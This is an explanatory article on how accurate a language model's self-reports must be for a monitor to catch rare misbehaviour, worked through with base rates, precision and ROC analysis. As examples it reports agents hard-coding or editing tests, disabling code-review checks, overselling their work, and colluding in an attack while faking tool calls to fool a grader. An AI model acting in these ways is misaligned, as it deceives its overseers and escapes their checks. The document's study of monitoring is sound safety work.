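# How accurate a language model's self-reports must be to detect rare misbehaviour

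## What a self-report monitor is and how its errors are counted

A self-report monitor checks a language model (a system such as ChatGPT or Claude, which produces text and increasingly acts on computers) using the model's own statements about itself. If the model states that it broke a rule, took a forbidden shortcut or has an aim its developers did not intend, the monitor raises an alarm and someone investigates. Most monitoring instead relies on an external monitor (a second model, a simpler classifier or a person) that judges the model from its outputs, its written reasoning or its internal activity.

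Developers want such checks because language models now work as agents that run commands, edit files and submit work with little supervision, and they sometimes cheat. For example, a coding agent that cannot make a program pass its tests can edit the tests. When cheating is rare, benign runs vastly outnumber bad ones, so a monitor that wrongly flags a small share of benign runs can raise more false alarms than true ones. A test of ordinary size may not reveal this problem. How accurate the self-reports must be depends on what the model is reporting and what one counts.

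### Three forms of self-report

The simplest arrangement is to ask the model once it has finished. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives an example in which a user wanted a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model's reasoning noted that exact counts were hard to ensure. It wrote the letter anyway and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. A system message then requested a report on the answer, instruction by instruction. For the word counts, the report's verdict was that the answer did not comply. (OpenAI had trained this model to write such reports, with a reward for their honesty alone.)

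Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, put a similar question to three of Anthropic's Claude models that had no special training. The coding tasks had tests that no correct solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. After each cheat, Ghosh asked for a final report to the user. In one report, the model wrote that the code passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". When they weren't asked, two of the three models handed in such work without ever mentioning the special case, mostly because they wrote no visible text at all. A monitor that asks the model is therefore different from one that waits for it to volunteer something, even when the model is the same.

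A model can also report during the task by calling a tool, which is a function it runs by writing the function's name and arguments. The advantage is that the alarm can arrive before the session ends. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models tools that open a channel to an AI or a human monitor. To open one, the model must give the type of misbehaviour, the reason it counts as misbehaviour, its severity, an exact quotation as evidence, a summary, and a reason for choosing this monitor over the other. In one session DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that a claim planted in the prompt might have swayed its answer, and it graded the problem as low in severity, while the outside judge graded it high. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, used a simpler tool of the same kind, called report_scheming.

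Not every reporting tool is a self-report monitor. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents a tool for reporting a broken test to an independent authority. These reports are about the agent's surroundings, not its conduct. If they were counted as admissions of cheating, almost all of them would be false alarms, because 98.7% came from runs with no cheating.

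The remaining form is a question about the model's internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered the activations of Claude Opus 4.1, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Lindsey subtracted the activations produced by a control text from those produced by text in capital letters, then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In the published example, the model said it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. With no injection, it said it detected nothing. In a working monitor, the question would be about a less contrived state, such as whether the model takes the current session for a test.

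### Why ask the model, and why the answer can be wrong

The reason to ask a model about itself is that it may have information that its output does not show. Philosophers use the term privileged access for the special way people know their own minds. For example, a person can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026). For language models, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a demanding test, in which the model has to judge its own state better than another model with the same outside information.

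Self-reports can easily fall short of that standard, even when they are correct. In one apparent success, a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, when told to write a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was. It was inferring the temperature from the sentence, as any reader could. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

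A self-report monitor can be useful even when the model bases its report on rereading its own output. For example, a model might reread a letter it wrote and find that the word counts are wrong. But a second model could do the same, which weakens the case for using self-reports instead of an external monitor. A monitor's reports do need to meet two of Lindsey's conditions for introspection. They must be accurate, and they must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. If a model is trained to answer that it has no hidden aims, its answer is accurate as long as it has none, but it isn't grounded, because the model would give the same answer if it did have them.

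One reason self-reports miss misbehaviour is that the model sometimes does not know it misbehaved, meaning that nothing in its computation would support the right answer. OpenAI traced almost all the missing admissions in its tests to this kind of confusion, in which the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not registered its mistake. Questions about a model's general tendencies have a related problem. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that when models describe themselves, they mostly state what is true of AI assistants in general.

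In other cases the model has the information but does not report it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) creates this situation by putting a hidden objective in the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the task), along with an order to keep it confidential. Ignorance cannot explain a denial there, because the objective is in the model's input. Golchin and Wetter interpret the failures to report in their own experiment the same way, arguing that their models are highly proficient with tools and so must have been unwilling to report. That inference seems hasty, because skill at calling a tool does not show that the model had recognised its conduct as misbehaviour.

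Even with access to a model's internals, it can be hard to tell whether the model doesn't know something or doesn't say it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and then asked the model about it. By default, its most likely answer was "no". But when the researchers read the answer forming at each layer, a strong "yes" appeared in the later-middle layers and faded in the last two or three. Whether that counts as not knowing or not saying is partly a matter of judgement. The difference matters in practice because a better question or more training may bring out information the model has, but rewording the question can't help if the information isn't there.

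### The table of outcomes

Errors are counted by comparing whether the alarm went off with whether it should have, regardless of what caused the error. In a made-up example, a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 sessions, and the other 900 are benign. A session is one complete run of the model on a task. Every rate that matters can be calculated from a table showing how many sessions of each kind did and did not set off the alarm.

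| | Misbehaviour | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 80 (true alarms) | 45 (false alarms) | 125 |
| **No alarm** | 20 (misses) | 855 (correct silences) | 875 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, *p* | share of sessions in which the misbehaviour occurs | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Sensitivity, *s* | share of misbehaving sessions that raise an alarm | 80 / 100 | 80% |
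| False-alarm rate, *f* | share of benign sessions that raise an alarm | 45 / 900 | 5% |
| Specificity, 1 − *f* | share of benign sessions that raise none | 855 / 900 | 95% |
| Precision | share of alarms that are true | 80 / 125 | 64% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm, *s*/*f* | how many times more probable an alarm is after misbehaviour than after benign conduct | 0.80 / 0.05 | 16 |

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from one column of the outcome table, while precision is calculated from the top row, which spans both columns. In *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a guide to these measures for medical screening, Trevethan (2017) describes how often people confuse the two kinds of measure, and compares the mistake to reasoning that because dogs have four legs, an animal with four legs is probably a dog. Here 80% of bad sessions raise an alarm, but only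 64% of alarms come from bad sessions, which is the figure that matters to whoever investigates the alarms.

That precision depends on the mix of bad and benign sessions as well as on the monitor. If the same monitor runs on 100 bad sessions and only 100 benign ones, it produces 80 true alarms and 5 false ones, so precision is 94% even though the monitor is no better. "False-alarm rate" can also be confusing, because people use it both for the share of benign sessions that raise an alarm (5%) and for the share of alarms that are false (36%, or 45 of 125, in the earlier example). From here on, it always means the share of benign sessions that raise an alarm. Published work also uses "recall" for sensitivity, "false-positive rate" for *f* and "positive predictive value" for precision.

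Overall accuracy, the share of sessions the monitor gets right, is a poor measure of how well it detects misbehaviour. Accuracy is 93.5% in the example (80 plus 855, out of 1,000), but a monitor that never raises an alarm would score 90%.

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a report is as evidence. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* defines it for medical tests the same way the table does. At a ratio of 1, an alarm is equally probable whether or not the model misbehaved, so it carries no information. A session without an alarm also has a ratio, 0.20/0.95 or about 0.21, so it is some evidence of good conduct, though not proof. The ratio can depend heavily on what the prompt contains. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the Qwen model whether a concept had been injected, with no further explanation, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without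 one, a ratio of 1.5. After they added a document on how a model might detect an injection, the probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%, a ratio of about 50.

The column a session falls into depends on its reference label, the verdict used to score the monitor. Ghosh gets the label from the construction of the tasks, while Golchin and Wetter use the verdict of another model, GPT-5, that reads the whole session. Golchin and Wetter define their main measure as the fraction of cases warranting a report in which the model files one, which is sensitivity. Under one set of instructions, however, their average is about 147%. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so the numerator must include false alarms from sessions where GPT-5 found nothing to report, or repeated alarms from one session.

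### What to count: actions, sessions or models

So far the unit has been the session. Suppose instead that the monitor asks after every action, each command or file edit, whether that action broke a rule, and that it gets a false "yes" for 0.1% of benign actions. A benign session of *n* actions stays quiet only if all *n* answers are right. If the errors are independent, the session's false-alarm rate is

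$$f_{\text{session}} = 1 - (1 - f_{\text{action}})^n$$

If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 100 harmless actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 1,000 actions, it is about 63%. A per-action error rate that looks negligible can therefore mean that most long sessions raise a false alarm.

Independence is a strong assumption, because one ambiguous instruction might provoke a false "yes" at every step of a few sessions and none anywhere else. In the extreme case, where a session has false reports at every step or at none, the rate per session is still only 0.1%. Real agents presumably fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, and counting false alarms over whole benign sessions would show where. Sensitivity also depends on the unit counted. If a session contains ten forbidden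 acts and the model reports one, the monitor catches the session but misses nine of the ten acts.

Medical imaging has the same problem. Din, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of cerebral aneurysms using artificial intelligence*, reviewed software that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. They could work out specificity only from studies that counted patients. For studies that counted individual aneurysms, they call the number of true negatives "arbitrary", because an artery has no fixed number of places where an aneurysm is absent. An agent's actions have no fixed number either. An analyst can count a single shell command that chains five operations as one action or five, and dividing actions more finely lowers the false-alarm rate per action while the number of false alarms stays the same.

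Counting small units also makes a test look larger than it is. The dental study *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Software in Intraoral, Panoramic, and CBCT Imaging* collected many findings from 15 examinations per type of scan. It gave no confidence intervals because findings from one patient are not independent, so the usual formulas would make the intervals too narrow. Similarly, 5,000 actions from 50 agent sessions provide much less information than 5,000 independent observations.

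### Acts and standing states

The true answer to "Did you disable the test?" can differ between sessions, but if a hidden aim came from training, the true answer to "Do you have a hidden aim?" stays the same until the model is retrained. For the second question, all 1,000 sessions therefore belong in the same column of the outcome table. The alarms are either all true or all false, so their precision must be 100% or 0% rather than a figure such as 64%.

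The rates can still be defined for a standing state such as an aim, but they are counted over models. The base rate is the probability that a model trained in this way has the aim, and sensitivity is the share of models with such an aim that report it. Estimating either requires a collection of models, some with a known aim and some without. Asking one model 1,000 times measures only how consistently it answers. If it answers "yes" 3 times, it may have an aim that it nearly always denies, or it may have none and occasionally report one falsely. More answers from the same model can't distinguish these cases unless we also know how often models with and without such an aim answer "yes".

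Tendencies that a model picked up in fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) are also standing states, but an answer can display such a tendency without describing it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) therefore grades answers that visibly perform the behaviour as a separate category. It counts a statement beginning "I tend to" as a prediction of behaviour, even when the predicted words sound like a refusal.

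The wording of the question does not determine which kind of report one has. Lindsey's injected thoughts are internal states, but they are present in some trials and absent from others, so one can count them trial by trial. The same is true of the hidden objectives in *Spilling the Beans*, which the experimenters put into some system prompts and left out of others, with 20 transcripts per model for each condition. Those transcripts fill both columns of the table and give an ordinary sensitivity and false-alarm rate. These rates apply to objectives the model can read in its prompt, and it may find an objective trained into its weights much harder to report.

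## How rare the misbehaviour is, and the false-alarm rate that follows

In the made-up table above, the model misbehaved in one session out of ten. Serious misbehaviour in real use seems to be much rarer, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. We need at least a rough idea of the base rate to judge whether a false-alarm rate of 1% is low enough.

### How often coding agents misbehave in real use

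Misbehaviour is easiest to study in coding agents, because they leave a full record of real work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to judge about 8,600 sessions against written criteria. Some sessions were internal to Transluce, and the others came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions from open-source developers.

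The judge looked for two behaviours. "Monitor evasion" means the agent weakened a check on its own work without the user's permission. In one case, an agent switched off the rule requiring code review before a merge, merged its own unreviewed change, and switched the rule back on. "Overselling" means the agent led the user to believe the work was more complete or better tested than the evidence supported. In one session, a broken tool kept returning empty answers to the agent's questions, and the agent wrote up a list of decisions the user had never made. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

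| | Public sessions, severe | Public sessions, any severity | Internal sessions, severe | Internal sessions, any severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitor evasion** | 1.9% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| **Overselling** | 1.8% | 34.7% | 0.1% | 5.7% |

The base rate depends heavily on how severe a case must be to count. Counting all overselling in the public sessions, rather than only the severe cases, raises the rate about nineteenfold. The rate also depends on whose sessions are judged. The same judge, using the same criteria, found almost nothing severe in the internal sessions. One reason may be that many sessions contain no review to evade. A single user in the public collection, whose project had explicit code review rules, accounts for 41 of the roughly 95 severe evasion cases. Without those 41, the severe evasion rate would be about 1.1%.

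These percentages come from a model's verdicts, so they include the judge's errors, and correcting for those takes a separate calculation. Transluce tried to limit false positives by having a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe finding. False negatives are harder to control. A judge can miss an agent that claims its work is ready but skipped a step it should have taken, because spotting the omission requires checking the whole transcript.

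Overselling is especially relevant to self-reports because it is itself a misleading statement by the model about its own work. By the judge's count, it occurred in over a third of the public sessions. The model may answer more honestly when asked directly, but this rate is a reason to doubt a monitor that relies on the model to volunteer its failures.

OpenAI's figures for its internal coding agents are far lower. The company has GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, and pass suspicious cases to people. Because this monitor is external, its results are evidence of how often agents misbehave, not how well they report it. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them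 from deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, then at most 1 session in 20,000 set off a moderate alert. This figure includes the staff tests and any false alarms but leaves out whatever the monitor missed, so it isn't quite a base rate. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure the miss rate on real traffic with confidence. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, but employees report only what they notice. The absence of top-level alerts likewise sets an upper bound on the rate of scheming only if we know how likely the monitor was to catch it.

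The severe-evasion rate in the public sessions is almost 400 times as high as 1 in 20,000. This gap shows that "misbehaviour" has no single base rate. It doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behave 400 times better, because the two monitors use different definitions on different kinds of work. Someone who wants to catch inflated claims of success might plan for 1 session in 50, while 1 in 10,000 could easily be too high for deliberate sabotage. The working example here is 1 in 10,000 because it lies between the two sets of evidence.

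### From the base rate to the precision of an alarm

Suppose a monitor covers *N* sessions. The model misbehaves in *pN* of them, and a share *s* of those raise an alarm, which gives *psN* true alarms. The remaining (1 − *p*)*N* sessions are benign, and a share *f* of them raise an alarm anyway, which gives (1 − *p*)*fN* false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

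$$\text{precision} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

If the base rate of misbehaviour is 1 in 10,000, a model would misbehave in 100 of one million sessions. A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 90 of those sessions. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 benign sessions, which is 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms would be correct, a precision of 0.9%. On a test with equal numbers of bad and benign sessions, the same monitor would have a precision of about 99%.

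It is often handier to write the formula in terms of odds, here the number of true alarms for each false one:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds of misbehaviour before any report, and the second is the likelihood ratio of an alarm. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies them by 90, which is strong evidence by most standards, but this raises them to only about 1 to 111.

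This form makes it easy to recalculate a published result for a different base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict an agent's unethical act from its earlier steps, applies the precision formula at a base rate of 8%. At that rate, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of 44%. The 8% is the share of user requests that are malicious, which *PreAct-Bench* uses as the closest available stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave, while acknowledging that the two differ. Evidence from real coding sessions suggests that 8% is too high for severe misbehaviour.

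One of the monitors in that test, Gemma3-27B, missed about 14% of the unethical cases and had a precision of 35% at the 8% base rate. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 14% and a likelihood ratio of about 6. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 0.06% of the monitor's alarms would be true. The same calculation applies to self-reports. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' Qwen model reached a likelihood ratio of about 50 when given the explanatory document. If a monitor's alarms had that ratio for misbehaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 sessions, about 0.5% of them would be true.

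### The largest false-alarm rate one can tolerate

A designer usually needs the calculation in reverse. They know roughly how rare the behaviour is and how many false alarms they can put up with for each true one, and they want to know how low *f* has to be. If *P* is the precision they need, solving the formula for *f* gives

$$f_{\max} = \frac{ps}{1-p} \times \frac{1-P}{P}$$

With a sensitivity of 90%, the limits are as follows.

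| Base rate | Largest *f* for 10% precision | Largest *f* for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.2% (1 benign session in 12) | 0.91% (1 in 110) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.81% (1 in 123) | 0.090% (1 in 1,110) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.081% (1 in 1,230) | 0.0090% (1 in 11,100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0081% (1 in 12,300) | 0.00090% (1 in 111,000) |

When misbehaviour is rare, 1 − *p* is close enough to 1 to ignore. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate can then be at most about the base rate times the sensitivity. For one alarm in ten to be true, the limit is nine times that.

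These limits apply to whole sessions, so a monitor that questions the model after each action needs a far lower false-alarm rate per action. If a session has 100 actions and errors are independent, keeping the session's false-alarm rate at 0.009% allows a false "yes" for only about one benign action in a million.

OpenAI's internal monitor suggests that a false-alarm rate of around 0.009%, the limit for 50% precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, is achievable for an external monitor that alerts sparingly. Even if all of its roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in 20 million sessions had been false, its false-alarm rate would have been 0.005%. But any monitor can get a very low false-alarm rate by rarely raising an alarm. The 0.009% limit assumes a sensitivity of 90%, and nobody knows the sensitivity of OpenAI's monitor on real traffic.

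False alarms are less of a problem than in the table for standing states such as a hidden aim, where the base rate is a probability over models. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain way of training gives a model a hidden aim. With *s* at 90% and *f* at 1%, both now counted over models, about 83% of alarms would be true. But it is hard to check whether *s* and *f* have those values when there are few models to test.

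### Why better sensitivity hardly helps precision

Making a monitor catch more misbehaviour does very little for its precision when the misbehaviour is rare, as variations on the example of one million sessions and 100 bad ones show.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
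| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 45% | 0.1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% adds only ten true alarms to a total of about ten thousand, because only ten cases were being missed. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold removes about 9,000 alarms and raises precision from 0.9% to 8.3%, slightly over ninefold. Another tenfold cut raises precision by a smaller factor, because by then true alarms make up a good part of the total.

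A designer could give up half the sensitivity in exchange for the first tenfold cut in the false-positive rate and still have almost five times the original precision. That may not be a good trade, because at 45% sensitivity the monitor misses 55 of the 100 bad sessions, and higher precision would do little to make up for missing an act of sabotage.

### The same problem in psychological tests, computer security and polygraphs

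The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 army recruits will adjust badly to military life, and that a questionnaire flags 55% of them along with 19% of the others. It flags 275 recruits correctly and 1,805 wrongly, so its precision is 13%. Overall, it classifies 7,970 of the 10,000 recruits correctly, while predicting that every recruit will adjust well would be correct for 9,500.

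A monitor meets their standard only if its precision is above 50%, meaning that more than half of its alarms are true (the right-hand column of the table of limits). This is because, compared with assuming that every session is benign, each true alarm corrects one mistake and each false alarm adds one. The standard is too strict for most safety monitoring because it treats a false alarm as being as bad as a miss. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to check an alarm and a miss could let an agent destroy a company's data, a monitor with a precision of 10% or even 1% may be well worth using.

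The closest case to monitoring AI agents is intrusion detection, in which software watches computer logs for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000 records. If the detector catches every one of these records and its false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are true. If it catches a more realistic 70% of them, 58% of its alarms are still true. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, even with perfect detection.

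Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He concluded from them that if half the alarms are false, most operators will already have stopped trusting the device. If so, the 10% column in the table of limits overestimates how many false alarms people will tolerate, although a reviewer whose only job is reading flagged transcripts may tolerate more than a plant operator with other work to do.

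The polygraph, or lie detector, resembles a self-report monitor in that the examiner questions the party under suspicion. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers an organisation with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. Suppose the test catches eight of the spies, but 16% of the loyal employees also fail it. Then about 1,600 people fail, and only one in 200 of them is a spy. Raising the threshold for failing shortens the list of suspects but misses more spies. If only 0.4% of loyal employees fail but eight of the ten spies pass, the list has two spies and about 40 loyal employees on it.

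False alarms in polygraph screening force a choice, according to the National Research Council, between damaging the careers of many loyal employees and paying for long investigations to find the few real threats among those who failed. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) reports the conclusion that the federal government should not rely on polygraphs to screen employees. Yet in investigations of specific, known events such as crimes, polygraphs can distinguish lying from truth at rates well above chance.

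The base rate explains part of that contrast, though the National Research Council points out that the test's accuracy could also differ between the two situations. If the police have five suspects and one of them is guilty, the odds for each suspect start at 1 to 4, and even a mediocre test is informative. A developer can ask a model about its conduct after every session, which resembles screening, or only after something else has gone wrong, which resembles investigating a crime. With the rates from the working example, a "yes" in routine questioning raises the probability of misbehaviour from 1 in 10,000 to 0.9%. If other evidence had already put that probability at 20%, the same "yes" would raise it to about 96%.

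### What a clean report is worth

Most of the time the model will report that nothing is wrong. With the same million sessions, 10 of the 100 bad ones raise no alarm, and neither do 989,901 of the benign ones. A clean report therefore leaves a probability of misbehaviour of about 1 in 99,000, down from 1 in 10,000. In general, the odds of misbehaviour shrink by the likelihood ratio of a clean report:

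$$\frac{1-s}{1-f} = \frac{0.10}{0.99} \approx 0.10$$

So a clean report lowers the probability about tenfold, a useful but modest reduction. The size of the reduction depends almost entirely on sensitivity. A clean report only halves the odds at 50% sensitivity but cuts them about a hundredfold at 99%, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% barely changes them. A developer who wants clean reports to be trustworthy therefore needs to raise sensitivity, whereas one who wants trustworthy alarms mainly needs to lower the false-alarm rate.

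The tenfold figure is easy to confuse with the share of clean reports that are correct, which is 99.999% in the example and looks much more impressive. But if the model always answered "nothing wrong", 99.99% of its reports would still be correct, because it misbehaved in only 1 session in 10,000. Axelsson makes the same point about break-ins, calling it the base-rate fallacy in reverse. At such a low base rate, the absence of an alarm almost always means that nothing is wrong, however poor the detector is. The accuracy of a model's clean reports is therefore no evidence of honesty or self-knowledge. Judging the reports requires counting how many of the bad sessions the model admitted.

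Even the tenfold figure is an average over different kinds of misbehaviour. Self-reports might reveal 99% of a model's careless shortcuts but only 5% of the deliberate acts it had reason to hide. If careless shortcuts make up most of the bad sessions, overall sensitivity will be high. But for the deliberate acts, a clean report has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, so it barely changes the probability that one occurred. Anyone who uses clean reports to rule out sabotage therefore needs to know how sensitive the reports are to sabotage specifically.

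### When misbehaviour comes in bursts

Misbehaviour that averages 1 in 10,000 sessions can still arrive all at once. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Less than three days after the first message, which was posted on the evening of 8 July, most of the agents then active on the board were taking part in the attack.

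If a developer ran 10 million sessions a year and those 700 were the only bad ones, the average base rate would be about 1 in 14,000, close to the working example. A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise 630 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones over the year, for a precision of 0.6%. No actual day would match that average, because all the bad sessions would fall in a single run. If that run had 30,000 agents, it would produce 630 true alarms and about 290 false ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms would be true. Every alarm from the rest of the year would be false. Reviewers who had learned from months of false alarms to ignore the monitor would also ignore it during the run, when most of the alarms were true.

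Clean reports also become much weaker evidence of good behaviour during a burst of misbehaviour. Among the 1,200 agents on the message board, 70 of the 700 attackers and 495 of the 500 others would raise no alarm, so about one clean report in eight would come from an attacker.

These figures also assume that sensitivity stays at 90% during the burst, which is doubtful because the agents were so alike. METR estimates that about 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of one internal model. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts to look for cheating. They did extensive research into faking or deleting parts of their own records, and roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some faked tool calls. Agents in that position might well all deny the attack for the same reason. A sensitivity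 of 90% could mean that 630 out of 700 agents admit it in each burst, but it could also mean that every agent admits it in nine bursts out of ten and none does in the tenth. With one burst a year, the first monitor would detect every burst, while the second would miss one entirely about once a decade.

Bursts of misbehaviour are easier to notice in one way, because they can raise the total number of alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a run of 30,000 agents with no misbehaviour would produce about 300 false alarms. If 700 of the agents joined an attack and only a tenth of those admitted it, the total would be about 363. If false alarms are independent, chance would rarely produce an excess that large, so a reviewer who knew the usual rate well could notice that something was wrong without knowing which reports to believe. But false alarms can also cluster, for example when every agent in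 a run receives the same ambiguous instruction, and then an excess of 60 may occur without any misbehaviour.

Knowing what causes a burst of misbehaviour can also give a developer a better base rate than the yearly average. ExploitGym estimates that roughly 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw, and METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. A developer can often find out which tasks have no honest solution, or at least which ones agents keep failing, and estimate *p* separately for those sessions. A false-alarm rate of 1% may be low enough there, even though the same monitor would produce more false alarms than reviewers could check if it were applied to everything else.

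## Deciding when a report counts as an alarm

The false-alarm rate of a self-report monitor depends partly on what its designer counts as an alarm. A report may fall between a full confession and a flat denial, such as when a model mentions a small doubt about one step, and the designer has to decide whether that is enough to call a reviewer. A rule that requires a clearer admission gives fewer false alarms but misses more misbehaviour. Signal detection theory separates the effect of this rule from how well the reports distinguish misbehaviour from acceptable behaviour.

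### Two distributions and a movable threshold

Suppose the monitor gives each report a score, with higher scores indicating stronger evidence of misbehaviour. Misbehaving sessions usually score higher than benign ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. The threshold is the lowest score that triggers an alarm. Lowering it increases both the sensitivity *s* and the false-alarm rate *f*.

Plotting *s* against *f* for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under it (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen misbehaving session scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

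The simplest mathematical model assumes that both groups of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. Measure scores so that the benign group has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call the mean of the misbehaving group *d*′ ("d-prime"). With a threshold at *t*,

$$f = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad s = 1 - \Phi(t - d')$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. If *z* is the inverse of Φ, eliminating *t* gives

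$$d' = z(s) - z(f), \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A sensitivity of 80% has a *z* of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% has a *z* of −3.72, so reaching both requires a *d*′ of about 4.56, or an AUC of about 0.9994. If a false-alarm rate of 1% is acceptable, the same sensitivity requires a *d*′ of about 3.17, or an AUC of about 0.987.

| *d*′ | AUC | Sensitivity at *f* = 1% | Sensitivity at *f* = 0.01% |
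|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 37% | 4% |
| 3.17 | 0.987 | 80% | 29% |
| 4.56 | 0.9994 | 99% | 80% |

If misbehaviour occurs in 1 session in 10,000 and half the alarms must be true, the last column gives the relevant false-alarm rate. At that rate, a monitor would miss about 7 in 10 bad sessions even with an AUC of 0.987, close to the maximum of 1.

Real scores may not fit the equal-spread model. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) compared correct and incorrect answers from three small models, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the score. The spreads differed in all 42 conditions, with one group roughly half to five sixths as wide as the other. Such differences matter a great deal at very low false-alarm rates. If a monitor reaches 80% sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 1%, equal spreads imply a sensitivity of 29% at 0.01%.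 If the benign scores are only 0.6 times as spread out as the misbehaving ones, it is 50%, and if the ratio is reversed, it is 7%. A developer who wants to know the sensitivity at 0.01% has to measure it there, because a result at 1% barely narrows it down.

### Discriminating better, or saying "yes" more readily

A model can admit more of its misbehaviour for two different reasons. It may have become better at telling bad sessions from benign ones, which raises *d*′. Or it may simply have become readier to say "yes", which moves it along the same curve. The criterion *c* measures this readiness:

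$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(s) + z(f)]$$

A positive *c* means that the model is biased towards answering "no". Suppose a new version of a model reports 60% of its misbehaviour, up from 40% in the old version, but its false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 4%. Its *d*′ has gone from 2.07 to 2.00, so it discriminates no better than before. The likelihood ratio of an alarm has fallen from 40 to 15, so a larger share of its alarms are false. Training that rewards confessions could easily produce this pattern, so a rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

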